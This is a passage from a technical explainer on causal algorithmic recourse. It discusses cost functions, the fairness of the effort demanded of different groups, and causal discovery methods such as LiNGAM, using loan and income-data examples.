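A single calculated intervention on a real system often misses its target, as Fujiwara, Izumitani and Shimizu point out in *Optimization and control applications through repeated interventions based on structural causal models*. They propose repeating interventions to correct the error. This is practical for someone who can adjust a machine's settings every hour, but a loan applicant who misses the threshold after changing jobs can't easily change jobs again, so the first calculation matters more in that case.

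### People with similar features

It might seem possible to avoid counterfactuals by looking at what happens to similar people. We could imagine an intervention on the whole population and then pick out the people who share the applicant's other features. Plečko and colleagues give an example where this goes badly wrong. Four features take the value 0 or 1:

- V1 = U1
- V2 = U2
- V3 = V1 and U3 (1 only if both are 1)
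- V4 = V2 or U4 (1 if at least one of them is 1)

Each noise variable is independently 1 with probability one half. The prediction is favourable when at least three of the four features are 1. A person whose features are all 0 is considering the action do(V1 = 1, V4 = 1).

For example, let V1 be enrolling on a course and V3 be passing it, so that U3 represents whether the person would pass if they enrolled. The action gives this person two 1s, and V2 stays at 0 because neither part of the action affects it. The result therefore depends on whether the person passes the course (V3).

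If we intervene on everyone and then pick out the people with V2 = 0 and V3 = 0, like the applicant, they all have exactly two 1s, so the probability of a favourable prediction is 0. But these people enrolled and failed. The applicant has a 0 for V3 because they never enrolled, which gives no information about whether they would pass.

The counterfactual calculation uses the features as they were before the action. V1 was 0, so V3 would be 0 whatever the value of U3. Abduction therefore leaves U3 at its prior probability of 1/2. After the action, V3 equals U3, so the probability of a favourable prediction is 1/2. When abduction gives probabilities for the noise rather than a single value, the result of the action is also a probability.

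In the loan example, the same mistake gives the answer that ignores causation. If we set everyone's salary to c and then look only at people whose savings are 25,000, their score is c + 125,000, so the salary needed is 100,000. Picking out people by their savings after the raise has the same effect as holding savings fixed.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid the mistake by matching people only on features that the action can't affect. In the four-variable example, this leaves only V2 to match on and gives the correct answer, 1/2. In the loan example, it leaves nothing to match on, because savings depend on salary, so the answer is the figure for the whole population, 90,000. This approach ignores what we could infer about the applicant's habits from their savings. The counterfactual calculation uses that information, but it depends on a stronger assumption.

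### When two models fit the same data

Plečko and colleagues show how strong the assumption is with a pair of models. In both, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, U follows a standard normal distribution, and the prediction is favourable when W is at least 1. The models differ only in the equation for W:

- in the first, W = X + U
- in the second, W = X + U when X is 0, and W = X − U when X is 1.

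A normal distribution with mean zero is symmetric, so U and −U have the same distribution. Among people with X = 1, W therefore has the same distribution in both models. Observational data have the same distribution under either model, and so do data from a randomised experiment that sets X to 0 or 1.

Suppose someone has X = 0, W = 0.5 and an unfavourable prediction. Abduction gives U = 0.5 in both models. If this person changes X to 1, the first model gives W = 1.5 and a favourable prediction. The second gives W = 0.5, and the prediction stays unfavourable. No amount of observational or experimental data can show which model is right.

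The data are more useful for a group than for one person. In both models, 16 per cent of people would have a favourable prediction if everyone's X were set to 0, and 50 per cent if it were set to 1. Of the people with an unfavourable prediction at X = 0, the action works for 41 per cent in the first model and 59 per cent in the second. Every other model that fits the data gives a share between these two. But the action helps entirely different people in the two models. In the first it helps those close to the threshold, with W between 0 and 1, and in the second it helps those furthest from it.

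We can build the same kind of ambiguity into the loan example with three models. In the first, the applicant's noise of 2,500 carries over to a higher salary, as in the additive model. In the second, the noise at each salary is independent of the noise at other salaries, so saving more than usual on 75,000 doesn't help predict savings on 85,000. In the third, the noise changes sign above a salary of 80,000, so people who save more than usual below that salary save less than usual above it. All three models give the same average savings and the same spread at every salary, but the first applicant's chance of approval differs greatly between them.

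| The applicant's noise at the new salary | Salary of 85,000 | Salary of 90,000 | Salary of 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated to before | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Opposite sign | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The third model is a far-fetched description of people, and it is reasonable to think that thrifty people mostly stay thrifty. But this is the bank's judgement about human behaviour, and the additive model's good fit to the bank's records doesn't confirm it. Records of the same people before and after a raise would be better evidence, to the extent that their other circumstances stayed the same.

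The bank controls its decision rule, so it can guarantee this applicant a loan if they return with a salary of 85,000 and savings of 28,000, provided it keeps the same model. But it can't guarantee that a salary of 85,000 will bring their savings to 28,000. Plečko and colleagues therefore require only that an action succeed with at least a chosen probability, given everything observed about the person, and they let that probability differ between actions. A bank might require more certainty before recommending a job change than before recommending closing a credit card, since a failed job change would harm the applicant much more.

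## Choosing the cheapest feasible action and comparing effort between groups

The refused loan applicant can reach the bank's threshold by earning 10,000 dollars more or by saving 5,000 more. Combinations of smaller changes would also work. To recommend one of these actions, the bank needs a number for the effort each one requires, called its cost. It also needs to know which actions the applicant can take.

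### The minimal intervention problem

Karimi and colleagues put both requirements into one search problem. An action A consists of a set of variables and a new value for each of them. The task is to

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), A ∈ F and x′ ∈ P,

where x stands for the person's current features and f for the prediction model. The features after the action, x′, come from abduction, action and prediction, so they include the side effects. F is the set of feasible actions, which the person could carry out, and P is the set of plausible results, meaning feature values that a real person might have.

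Karimi and colleagues measure an action's cost by adding up the changes in the variables that the person acts on, each divided by that variable's range in the data. The raise costs 10,000/R1 and the extra savings cost 5,000/R2, where R1 and R2 are the ranges of salary and savings. The raise therefore costs less if R1 is more than twice R2. This is true in the simulation, where they report that the savings action costs about twice as much as the raise. The raise also increases savings by 3,000 dollars, but this doesn't add to the cost because the applicant doesn't act on savings directly.

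The older approach turns a counterfactual explanation into advice. As we saw, making the changes in an explanation produces the features it describes, in general, only if the changed features don't affect any others. So explanations always work as advice if no feature affects any other, but a bank's features would rarely be this independent. When the changed features do affect others, the applicant has to hold the affected features at their current values. This can be hard, but most cost functions give it a cost of zero because those features don't change.

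If the advice from an explanation is feasible and changes the prediction, it also costs at least as much as the cheapest intervention, because it is one of the actions in the search. The costs are equal when the explanation picks the cheapest action. The argument requires the same cost function on both sides and a correct causal model, since a wrong model can make a cheap action look successful when it isn't.

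### Which actions are feasible

A change can be plausible but not feasible. A higher credit score is plausible for the applicant because many similar people have one, but raising it is not a feasible action because nobody can act directly on a credit score.

If features didn't affect each other, a feature could change only when someone acted on it. In a causal model it can also change because one of its causes does. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of variable, each with its own constraint on the search:

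- Immutable variables, such as race, can't change at all. The search leaves them out of every action, and also leaves out their causes, because acting on a cause would change the immutable variable too. If race can't change, for instance, neither can birthplace.
- Some variables can change although nobody can act on them directly. The search leaves a credit score out of every action but still allows actions on its causes, such as salary, and the score then changes with them.
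- Actionable variables, such as a bank balance, can be part of an action, sometimes under conditions.

The conditions can depend on a variable's current value, as with age, which can only rise. They can also depend on other variables. Someone on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit, and a patient may be able to have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. To turn the surgery condition into mathematics, write [s] for a number that is 1 if the statement s is true and 0 if it is false. The constraint is then

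[blood pressure is normal] ≥ [patient has surgery].

This fails only when the patient has surgery and their blood pressure is not normal, because 0 is not at least 1.

### The test on German credit records

Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the German credit records, treating gender as immutable. The causal advice for the 32-year-old man from the previous section was to wait a year and borrow $800 less, which would reverse the prediction. The lowest-effort advice that ignored causation was to wait six years. Following the causal advice took 42 per cent less effort.

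This figure depends on how the cost function weighs years against dollars. Measured in years of waiting, the older advice has a cost of 6 and the causal advice about 3.5. The causal advice includes only one year of waiting, so the function treats borrowing $800 less as equivalent to waiting about two and a half more years. If the man needed the full amount he had asked for, he might prefer to wait.

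For 50 refused people, following the older methods' advice would have taken on average 39 per cent more effort (± 24) when the predictor was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more (± 8) when it was a decision tree. Given the result above, it couldn't have taken less, so the test measures only the size of the difference. These figures are calculated, since no applicant followed the advice.

### Searching for the action

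The search covers which variables to act on and which values to give them. With n actionable variables, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of variables to act on, which is 15 for four variables and over a million for 20. If we try ten new values for each variable, four variables give 14,640 possible actions and ten variables give about 26 billion.

Programs that find counterfactual explanations can also find the feasible action that takes the least effort if we replace their addition, x + a, with the formula for a person's features after an action. Karimi and colleagues adapted one such program, MACE, which relies on a satisfiability solver to look for values that make a set of logical statements true. Other programs use gradients or simulated evolution. All of them need a separate search for each refused person, which is slow for an online lender that makes instant decisions.

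Majumdar and Valera (2024), in *CARMA*, replace the separate searches with neural networks that they train once. All the refused applicants share the same causal model and the same prediction model, so what the networks learn from some applicants also applies to others. CARMA works in four steps:

1. A causal normalising flow, a neural network trained beforehand on the data and the causal graph, turns the person's features into noise values. This is the abduction step.
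2. The mask network gives each actionable feature a probability of being in the action, then draws a yes or no for each.
3. The action network proposes a new value for each chosen feature.
4. The flow calculates all the features after the action, and the prediction model evaluates them.

Training adjusts the mask and action networks to reduce the effort the actions require, with a penalty for actions that leave the prediction unfavourable. It doesn't need examples of the best actions, but it needs gradients, so the prediction model must be differentiable, which excludes random forests. The mask's yes-or-no choices aren't differentiable either, so training uses a smooth approximation instead. The flow doesn't need the structural equations, but it assumes that they are smooth and invertible, that the causal graph has no cycles, and that no hidden cause affects more than one feature.

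Majumdar and Valera found that CARMA came close to a search with perfect causal knowledge and took far less time. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) extended CARMA and compared it with a grid search that used the true equations. The grid search took over two hours to find actions for everyone, while the trained networks took about ten minutes. The networks' actions required about a fifth more effort on average, but the networks succeeded for slightly more people. A bank can quickly check any proposed action against its models. If that action fails, another might still work, whereas an exhaustive search can show that no action on its grid does.

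### Choosing the cost function

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lists the common cost functions as distances between feature values, shifts in percentile, and costs learned from people's comparisons. Even for the loan applicant, simple measures of effort can give different results. In the simulation, the standard deviation is about 31,600 dollars for salaries and about 9,800 dollars for savings. If we treat both as normally distributed, the two actions compare as follows.

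| Measure of effort | Salary up by 10,000 | Savings up by 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dollars | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Percentage change | 13% | 20% |
| Share of the population overtaken | about 10% | about 20% |

Savings are the easier option in dollars, but salary is easier on the other two measures. One version of the percentile measure takes the logarithm of the share of people still above the applicant, so the same gain counts as more effort near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts as over six times as much effort as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

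The advice also depends on how we combine changes in several features. Suppose we divide each change by the feature's standard deviation and count extra savings on top of what the applicant usually saves. If the cost is the sum of the changes, the cheapest action is the raise of 10,000 alone. If the cost is the Euclidean distance, which squares the changes before adding them, two moderate changes can cost less than one large one, and the cheapest action is a raise of about 7,200 plus about 1,400 of extra savings. People may find one change easier to manage than two, which is a reason to prefer the sum.

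Euclidean distance is still a standard measure. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, uses the average distance between people's features before and after the recommended change. For the loan applicant, this distance would include the 3,000 dollars of savings that follow from the raise, so it would count a side effect as effort.

These measures don't use people's opinions of how hard a change is. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) proposes asking people which of two sets of changes would be easier, because people find comparing easier than assigning numbers. Comparisons covering every possible set of features are enough to recover exactly how hard each feature is to change, and fewer were also enough in simulations.

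The Bradley–Terry model can turn comparisons into numbers by giving each item i a positive score s_i. The probability that people judge item i harder than item j is s_i/(s_i + s_j). If changing income has a score of 3 and reducing the loan has a score of 1, three quarters of people would call changing income harder.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, tested popular cost functions on four measures of whether they meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. Methods that use the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only after the researchers scaled them up by using large language models in place of human judges. The method they recommend relies partly on language models' judgements of what people find hard. Scores pooled over many judges also can't reflect one applicant's circumstances, such as being unable to work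 longer hours because they care for a relative.

### Asking people what they can change

Budde and colleagues propose asking the applicants themselves, before calculating any recommendation. An applicant first marks the features they can't change, which the researchers call hard constraints. They can then rank the remaining features by difficulty or rate each one on a scale. These soft constraints become weights in the person's own cost function,

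cost = Σ wi·costi,

where wi is larger for features that the person finds harder to change. Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, because a false answer would lead to advice that doesn't suit them.

To see what such constraints do, Budde and colleagues used loan data generated from known equations that model the German credit records. Applicants could in general act on four features: income, savings, the loan amount and its duration. The researchers had no real answers from applicants, so they randomly chose which features each person could change.

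The table shows how many people received an action that changed the prediction. The grid search accepted only plausible results, meaning features at least as likely in the data as the person's original ones, while the networks favoured such results but did not require them.

| Features each person can change | Success, grid search | Success, networks | Plausible results, networks |
|---|---|---|---|
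| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

Budde and colleagues call the success rate validity, but they calculate it over everyone who asks for recourse. It therefore combines validity in the narrower sense, the share of recommended actions that change the prediction, with coverage, the share of refused people for whom a method finds any action. The grid search uses the true equations, so its success rate falls only because it finds actions for fewer people. The networks keep their success rate high by recommending increasingly unusual combinations of features.

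The average cost of the grid search's actions rose only from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one. But this average includes only successful recommendations, so people left with no option don't affect it. On records of real loan applicants, random hard constraints reduced the networks' success rate from 88 to 75 per cent, while the average cost fell slightly. Comparisons of average cost should therefore also consider how many people received a successful recommendation.

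Soft constraints had milder effects. The grid search's success rate stayed at 96 per cent when people ranked all four features, because every feature remained available. The average cost, calculated without the personal weights, rose to between 0.070 and 0.074 because the search now avoided some small changes that people disliked. The share of people advised to change their least preferred feature fell from 61 per cent to between 39 and 49 per cent, depending on how steeply the weights increased with rank. The networks reduced this share from 85 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent, but fewer of their results were plausible.

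An applicant might rank a feature last because they can't change it at all. If the bank asks only for a ranking, it might still advise them to change that feature, so its questions need to let applicants answer "never".

### When a fair model demands unequal effort

Once a bank can calculate how much effort recourse would take for each refused person, it can compare that effort between groups, such as men and women. Most fairness tests cover only the decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, point out that a model can pass all the standard tests of its decisions and still reach them differently for different groups. For example, it might approve two applicants from different groups while counting debt more heavily against one of them.

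von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show with a credit card example that fair decisions can also demand unequal effort. In two groups, income follows a normal distribution centred on the approval threshold. Its standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The model approves everyone above the threshold, and this is always the correct decision. Half of each group gets a card and the model makes no errors, so approval rates and error rates are equal. But refused people in the first group fall short by 0.8 on average, and those in the second group by 1.6. Approval depends only on which side of the threshold a person is on, whereas effort depends on how far below it they are.

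The decisions in this example also meet a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires that each person would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group. Belonging to the other group would double or halve a person's distance from the threshold but never move them across it.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define fairness of recourse at two levels, both using the cost of a person's cheapest successful intervention:

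- At the group level, they average this cost over the refused people in each group. The measure of unfairness is the largest difference between any two groups' averages.
- At the individual level, they compare the person's cost with that of their counterfactual twin, the same person with the same noise values but in a different group. The measure of unfairness is the largest difference for anyone in the data.

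Recourse is fair when the measure is zero. An earlier measure used the average distance to the decision threshold and ignored side effects. For example, suppose two refused applicants both earn 75,000 and have savings of 25,000, but people in the first applicant's group save 30 per cent of any extra income and people in the second's save 10 per cent. Both are 25,000 points short of the threshold. The first needs a raise of 10,000. The second gains only 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 points from each extra dollar of salary, so needs a raise of about 16,700.

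Recourse can be fair at the group level but unfair to every individual. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give an example with one feature that is 0 or 1, where the model approves people with a 1. Each person's feature depends on a coin flip that gives 0 or 1. In one group the feature equals the result, and in the other it is the opposite. Half of each group is refused, and all refused people need the same change. But with the same coin flip, each of them would have been approved in the other group without any effort.

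### The case study on income data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues looked for such differences in the Adult dataset, which has more than 45,000 records that researchers use to predict who has a high income. Their model did not use sex, age or nationality, and it was right for 78.4 per cent of people. Their causal graph came from earlier studies and showed these three attributes affecting marital status, education and work. They chose ten people with an unfavourable prediction from each of the eight combinations of sex, age group and nationality, and calculated the action that required the least effort for each person and for their seven counterfactual twins.

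The largest difference in average cost, 33.3, was between older women from the US and older women from other countries. The largest difference in distance to the threshold was between older men from the US and older women from other countries. A person's cost differed from their twins' by 24.3 on average. The largest such difference, 61.5, was for a woman of at least 38 from outside the US who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week without pay.

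| Version of this person | Main change recommended | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 38 or over, non-US (the real person) | 92 hours of work a week | 67.0 |
| Woman, 38 or over, US | Professional school | 6.4 |
| Woman, under 38, non-US | 92 hours of work a week | 68.0 |
| Woman, under 38, US | 92 hours of work a week | 64.7 |
| Man, 38 or over, non-US | 92 hours of work a week | 61.7 |
| Man, 38 or over, US | Professional school | 5.5 |
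| Man, under 38, non-US | 92 hours of work a week | 64.2 |
| Man, under 38, US | Professional school | 6.2 |

The sizes of these costs mean little. The woman's cost of 67 is the difference between 92 and 25 hours, so one more hour of work a week counts about as much as one more level of education. This makes several years of professional school look ten times easier than longer hours. A different scale would change the gap greatly. But the kind of advice also differs between the versions, however we read the scale. Five of the eight would have to work more than 13 hours a day, seven days a week. Few people could do that, so the search needed a tighter limit on feasible hours.

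### Remedies

One remedy is to use a prediction model that relies only on features that group membership doesn't affect. This guarantees individually fair recourse if the feasible actions and the effort they require are also the same for a person and their twins. However, it reduces accuracy, because sex or ethnicity may affect most of the useful features. In one of von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, a classifier using all features was right for 89.5 per cent of people, and one using only the unaffected features was right for 67.4 per cent.

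The model can regain the lost accuracy by also using the noise variables of the affected features, which capture individual differences that don't come from a person's group. This version reached 89.6 per cent accuracy and was still individually fair, but it used the true noise values from the simulation. A bank would have to infer these values by abduction, and no data can fully confirm that the inferred values are correct.

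This version should also be fair between groups, since the noise has the same distribution in both, but the measured gap in average effort was 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the classifier with all features. Each figure came from 50 refused people per group, so the gap is probably due to chance. The case study on income data had only ten people per group, so similar caution applies to its group averages.

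A bank could also make fair recourse a goal of training. This is difficult for causal recourse, since the effort required of each person is found by searching over many sets of variables and doesn't change smoothly with the model. In *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, Boxer and Neill train the decision model with the aim that realistic recommendations exist for many people, lead to approval, and are fair.

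In the credit card example, changing the model can't equalise effort unless it approves everyone or no one, because the difference lies in people's incomes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore suggest changing the incomes, for instance with a subsidy. Of the subsidies they compare, the one that reduces the gap most, and costs the most, gives 1.5 to everyone in the second group who is more than 1.5 below the threshold. About 23 per cent of the group receives it, and nobody crosses the threshold, so no decisions change. But the average shortfall of the group's refused members falls from 1.6 to about 0.9, close to the first group's 0.8. The public pays for a subsidy, whereas the bank would bear the cost of changing the model.

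Budde and colleagues show how unfairness can arise even when group membership doesn't affect any feature. They added an invented race attribute to their loan data, assigned at random, and let each person change only two features. These were more likely to be income and savings for 90 per cent of white people and 5 per cent of non-white people, and more likely to be the loan's amount and duration for everyone else. Race had no effect on the features or the predictions, but the recommendations still differed by race in plausibility and in the effort they required. Women already needed more effort than men, and non-white women fared worst. A prediction model that uses only features unaffected by race would not remove this kind of gap, because the groups have different feasible actions.

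### Comparing people with similar features

Describing a person's counterfactual twin requires knowing what their life would have been like with a different sex or nationality. In *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022) compare real people instead. For a given person, they select the people in the data with the most similar features and divide them by group. They calculate the least effort each person with an unfavourable prediction would need to change it, then divide one group's average by the other's. A ratio of 1 means equal effort. Earlier work on equality of effort considered changes to only one variable at a time, whereas recourse allows changes to several and includes their effects on other variables.

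The ratio leaves out people for whom no action works, so Raimondi and colleagues add a second measure, the difference between the groups in the share of people who have any recourse. Their experiments did not test this measure, because they placed so few limits on the actions that everyone had recourse.

In the German credit records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the protected group's average cost was about 1.3 times the other group's over the whole dataset, but about 3 times among the most similar fifth of people. In simulated data where group membership directly affected one feature, the ratio instead fell from about 2 overall to 1.5 among similar people. One reason may be that matching on a feature removes some of the group's influence on it. If belonging to a group lowers people's incomes, comparing only people with the same income leaves this disadvantage out. It therefore makes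 sense to report the ratio for several neighbourhood sizes, as Raimondi and colleagues do.

The two approaches also differ when a refused person's twin would have been approved. The twin's cost is then zero, so the refused person's whole cost counts as unfair under the individual measure. But Raimondi and colleagues found that these people had considerably lower recourse costs than other refused people. They tend to be close to the threshold, so a change of group is enough to move them across it. A bank that looked only for decisions that depend on group membership would therefore miss many of the people who have the most to change.

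## Estimating the causal model and allowing for errors in it

The advice to earn 85,000 dollars works only if salary affects savings. If savings affected salary instead, perhaps because people with savings can afford to retrain or to hold out for a better job, a pay rise would leave the applicant's savings at 25,000. At a salary of 85,000 the applicant would score 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000, which is 15,000 points short, and would need a salary of 100,000. So the bank has to know which variable affects the other, or find an action that works either way.

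### Where causal models come from

Most methods for causal recourse start from a graph that someone drew using knowledge of the subject. Many of the arrows are easy to draw. As Kaddour and colleagues point out, nobody would expect a slippery pavement to cause rain. In credit data, age can affect income but income can't affect age, and this year's salary can't affect a degree finished ten years ago. Salary and savings are harder because either could plausibly affect the other. Experts can rarely supply the numbers, such as the 30 per cent of salary that people save, so someone has to estimate these from data even when the graph is certain.

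An experiment can determine the direction of causation between savings and salary. The bank could pay a bonus into the savings accounts of randomly chosen customers and compare their salaries with those of other customers a few years later. If the customers with the bonus earned more, the bank could conclude that savings affect salary, since choosing at random removes other reasons why the two groups might differ. The bank can't test the reverse effect this way because it can't assign salaries at random.

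The remaining source is the bank's existing records. Working out the graph from such records is called causal discovery, and it always needs some assumption that links patterns in the data to causes.

### Markov equivalence classes

The oldest discovery methods look for conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among people with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Suppose education affects salary, salary affects savings, and education has no other effect on savings. Then, among people with the same salary, knowing someone's education doesn't help to predict their savings.

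This pattern fits more than one graph. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, works through a chain of this kind and finds three graphs with the same conditional independence:

- education → salary → savings
- education ← salary → savings
- education ← salary ← savings

These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. If the relationships are linear and the noise is normal, all three fit the data equally well, however many records we collect. But they lead to different recommendations. If each year of education adds b to salary and each dollar of salary adds c to savings, a year of education adds b × c to savings in the first graph and nothing in the other two.

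A fourth graph, education → salary ← savings, is not in the class. In this graph, education and savings would be unrelated in the whole population but related among people on the same salary, because someone with a good salary and little education probably has savings. The data can therefore rule this graph out. In general, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same places where two unconnected causes point to a common effect. Researchers draw a class as one diagram, with arrows where all its graphs agree on the direction and plain lines elsewhere.

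One piece of expert knowledge can determine the direction of several arrows. If everyone in the data finished their education before starting their job, education can't be an effect of salary. This leaves only the first graph, so the bank also learns that salary affects savings and not the reverse. An experiment can determine these directions too, if it changes the right variable. Randomising salary would distinguish all three graphs, but randomising savings would not separate the first from the second, because savings affects nothing else in either of them.

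With only salary and savings, there are two possible graphs and neither implies any independence, so these methods can't choose between them. If both salaries and the noise in savings were normally distributed, the reversed model would fit perfectly. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) gives the formula for its coefficient, which in the loan example is

0.3 × Var(X1)/Var(X2) ≈ 3.12,

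where Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the reversed model each extra dollar of savings therefore adds about 3.12 dollars to salary. This isn't 1/0.3 = 3.33, because the noise weakens the prediction in both directions.

### How LiNGAM finds the direction

LiNGAM, which Blöbaum and Shimizu used to estimate the graph of the car data, can distinguish between the two directions. It assumes that the relationships are linear, the graph has no cycles, and the noise variables are independent and non-Gaussian (*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, 2012).

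To see why the shape of the noise helps, suppose that salaries are spread evenly between 50,000 and 150,000, and that U2, the noise in savings, is spread evenly between −5,000 and 5,000. Savings then vary over a range of 10,000 at every salary. But the range of salaries is different at different levels of savings. People with savings of 30,000 can have any salary from about 83,000 to 117,000, while people with savings of 50,000 all earn 150,000, because only the highest salary and the largest noise together give savings that high. We would not expect this difference if salary were caused by savings plus independent noise.

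Ni gives the general argument. Leaving out constants, savings are X2 = b·X1 + U2. If we regress salary on savings and get a coefficient a, the residual, which is the part of salary that the regression doesn't explain, is

X1 − a·X2 = (1 − ab)·X1 − a·U2.

Both savings and this residual are mixtures of X1 and U2. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such mixtures can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is normally distributed. So if either X1 or U2 is not normal, the residual depends on savings, and we can tell that this direction is wrong. In the right direction, the residual is just U2, which is independent of salary. The test has to be for independence, not just correlation, because the residuals of an ordinary regression are uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions.

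DirectLiNGAM, a later version of the method, extends this comparison to many variables:

1. For each variable, regress all the others on it and measure how strongly the residuals depend on it.
2. Choose the variable with the least dependence. This is a root, with no causes among the others.
3. Subtract its contribution from the other variables, and repeat with what remains.

The result is a causal order, and regressions in that order give the strengths of the arrows.

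In practice, LiNGAM is weak when the noise is close to normal, because a sample of ordinary size then contains little information about causal direction. *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) notes that noise is often non-Gaussian but can't be detected as such. Credit records also contain yes-or-no features, such as whether someone owns a home. Although these are not normally distributed, Ni points out that LiNGAM relies on linear mixtures of independent noise, so discrete features need other methods.

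Instead of assuming non-Gaussian noise, one can assume, for example, that all the noise variables have the same variance. A root then has the lowest variance, because every other variable adds the variation of its causes to its own noise. In the loan example this rule would wrongly make savings the cause of salary, because savings have a standard deviation of 9,800 dollars and salaries have one of 31,600 dollars. If the bank recorded salaries, but not savings, in thousands of dollars, the same rule would make salary the cause. Anyone using a method that relies on variances should therefore explain why the units are comparable.

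### When the graph is right but the equations are uncertain

A bank that knows the causal graph still has to estimate the equations, and a small error can make its recommendation fail. The action that requires the least change takes the applicant only to the threshold. If this applicant saves 25 per cent of any extra pay instead of the estimated 30 per cent, a salary of 85,000 brings savings of 27,500 and a score of 222,500, which is below the threshold, so the bank refuses the loan again.

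Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, in general, no data is enough to guarantee recourse without the true equations, unless the action affects no other feature. They therefore propose two methods for finding actions that succeed with high probability.

Their first method uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. After fitting, it gives high probability to smooth curves that pass close to the records. The curves agree where there are many records and fan out where there are few. The method works as follows:

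1. Fit a Gaussian process to each feature that has causes, assuming that the noise is normal and adds to the curve.
2. Estimate the person's noise. Since the curve is uncertain, this gives a range of values and not one number.
3. Draw many possible versions of the person's features after the action, in causal order, from the uncertain curves and noise.
4. Accept the action only if the average prediction exceeds the threshold by γ standard deviations of the prediction, the margin introduced earlier.

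This makes the safety margin depend on how much data the bank has near the salary that an action would bring. If hardly anyone in the records earns that salary, the possible curves differ more there, so the standard deviation grows and the action needs a larger margin to pass.

The second method averages over similar people, as described in the section on effects for one person. It makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It uses neural networks that generate random values of each feature to estimate how that feature varies among people with the same direct causes. Plečko and colleagues say earlier causal methods must either assume additive noise or give advice that isn't specific to the person.

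Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested both methods on their simulated loan data with seven features, this time without giving the methods the true equations. The table shows the validity of the advice and, in brackets, its average cost, which is the size of the change relative to each feature's range. The last two rows use a margin of γ = 2.5.

| Source of the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
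|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| Linear regression | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
| Kernel regression, which fits curves | 41% (15.6) | 87% (11.1) | 92% (15.1) |
| Gaussian processes | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
| Similar people | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |

With logistic regression as the prediction model, advice from linear equations required about as much effort as the best possible advice but failed four times out of five. Advice from Gaussian processes worked for everyone and required 14 per cent more effort than the best possible advice. The similar-people method required 50 per cent more effort and failed for 6 per cent of people. The test favours Gaussian processes somewhat, because it kept each person's noise fixed, as that method assumes.

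The order changed in a smaller test with three features and noise that was not additive. The similar-people method succeeded for everyone, Gaussian processes for 95 per cent and kernel regression for 70 per cent. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest choosing a method according to what the noise represents. Carrying the noise over to the new situation makes sense if it mostly reflects lasting facts about the person, such as thrift, but averaging over similar people is safer if it reflects circumstances that may change between two loan applications. A bank can also use different methods for different features, since it estimates each one separately.

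### Hidden common causes

Both methods assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the features, and so does the basic form of LiNGAM. Family wealth could easily break this assumption, because it may help people into well-paid jobs and also add to their savings. Ni gives the resulting error for a linear model. If a hidden cause H adds λ1·H to salary and λ2·H to savings, the regression of savings on salary gives

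b + λ1·λ2·Var(H)/Var(X1)

instead of the true effect b.

Suppose that family wealth accounts for a fifth of the variance in salaries, and that wealth which adds one dollar to salary also adds 50 cents directly to savings. The estimated effect of salary on savings is then too high by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If people in the bank's records save 30 cents of each extra dollar of salary, a pay rise adds only 20 cents per dollar to savings. Each dollar of salary then adds 2 points to the score rather than 2.5, so the applicant needs a raise of 12,500. A raise of 10,000 would bring their score only to 220,000.

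Collecting more records doesn't remove this error, and tests of conditional independence may not detect it. If savings in turn affected a credit rating, salary and the rating would be independent among people with the same savings, with or without the hidden cause. Some extensions of LiNGAM can mark pairs of variables that seem to share a hidden cause, so the bank can at least see where its estimates are unreliable.

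*Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) calculates the lowest and highest effect that the data allow, instead of estimating a single effect. The method needs the causal graph and features with a limited number of values, but it makes no assumption about the equations. Suppose salary and savings are each either low or high. A person's savings can then respond to salary in only four ways: low whatever the salary, high whatever the salary, high only on a high salary, or high only on a low one. The unknown noise matters only because it determines which of these four types a person is.

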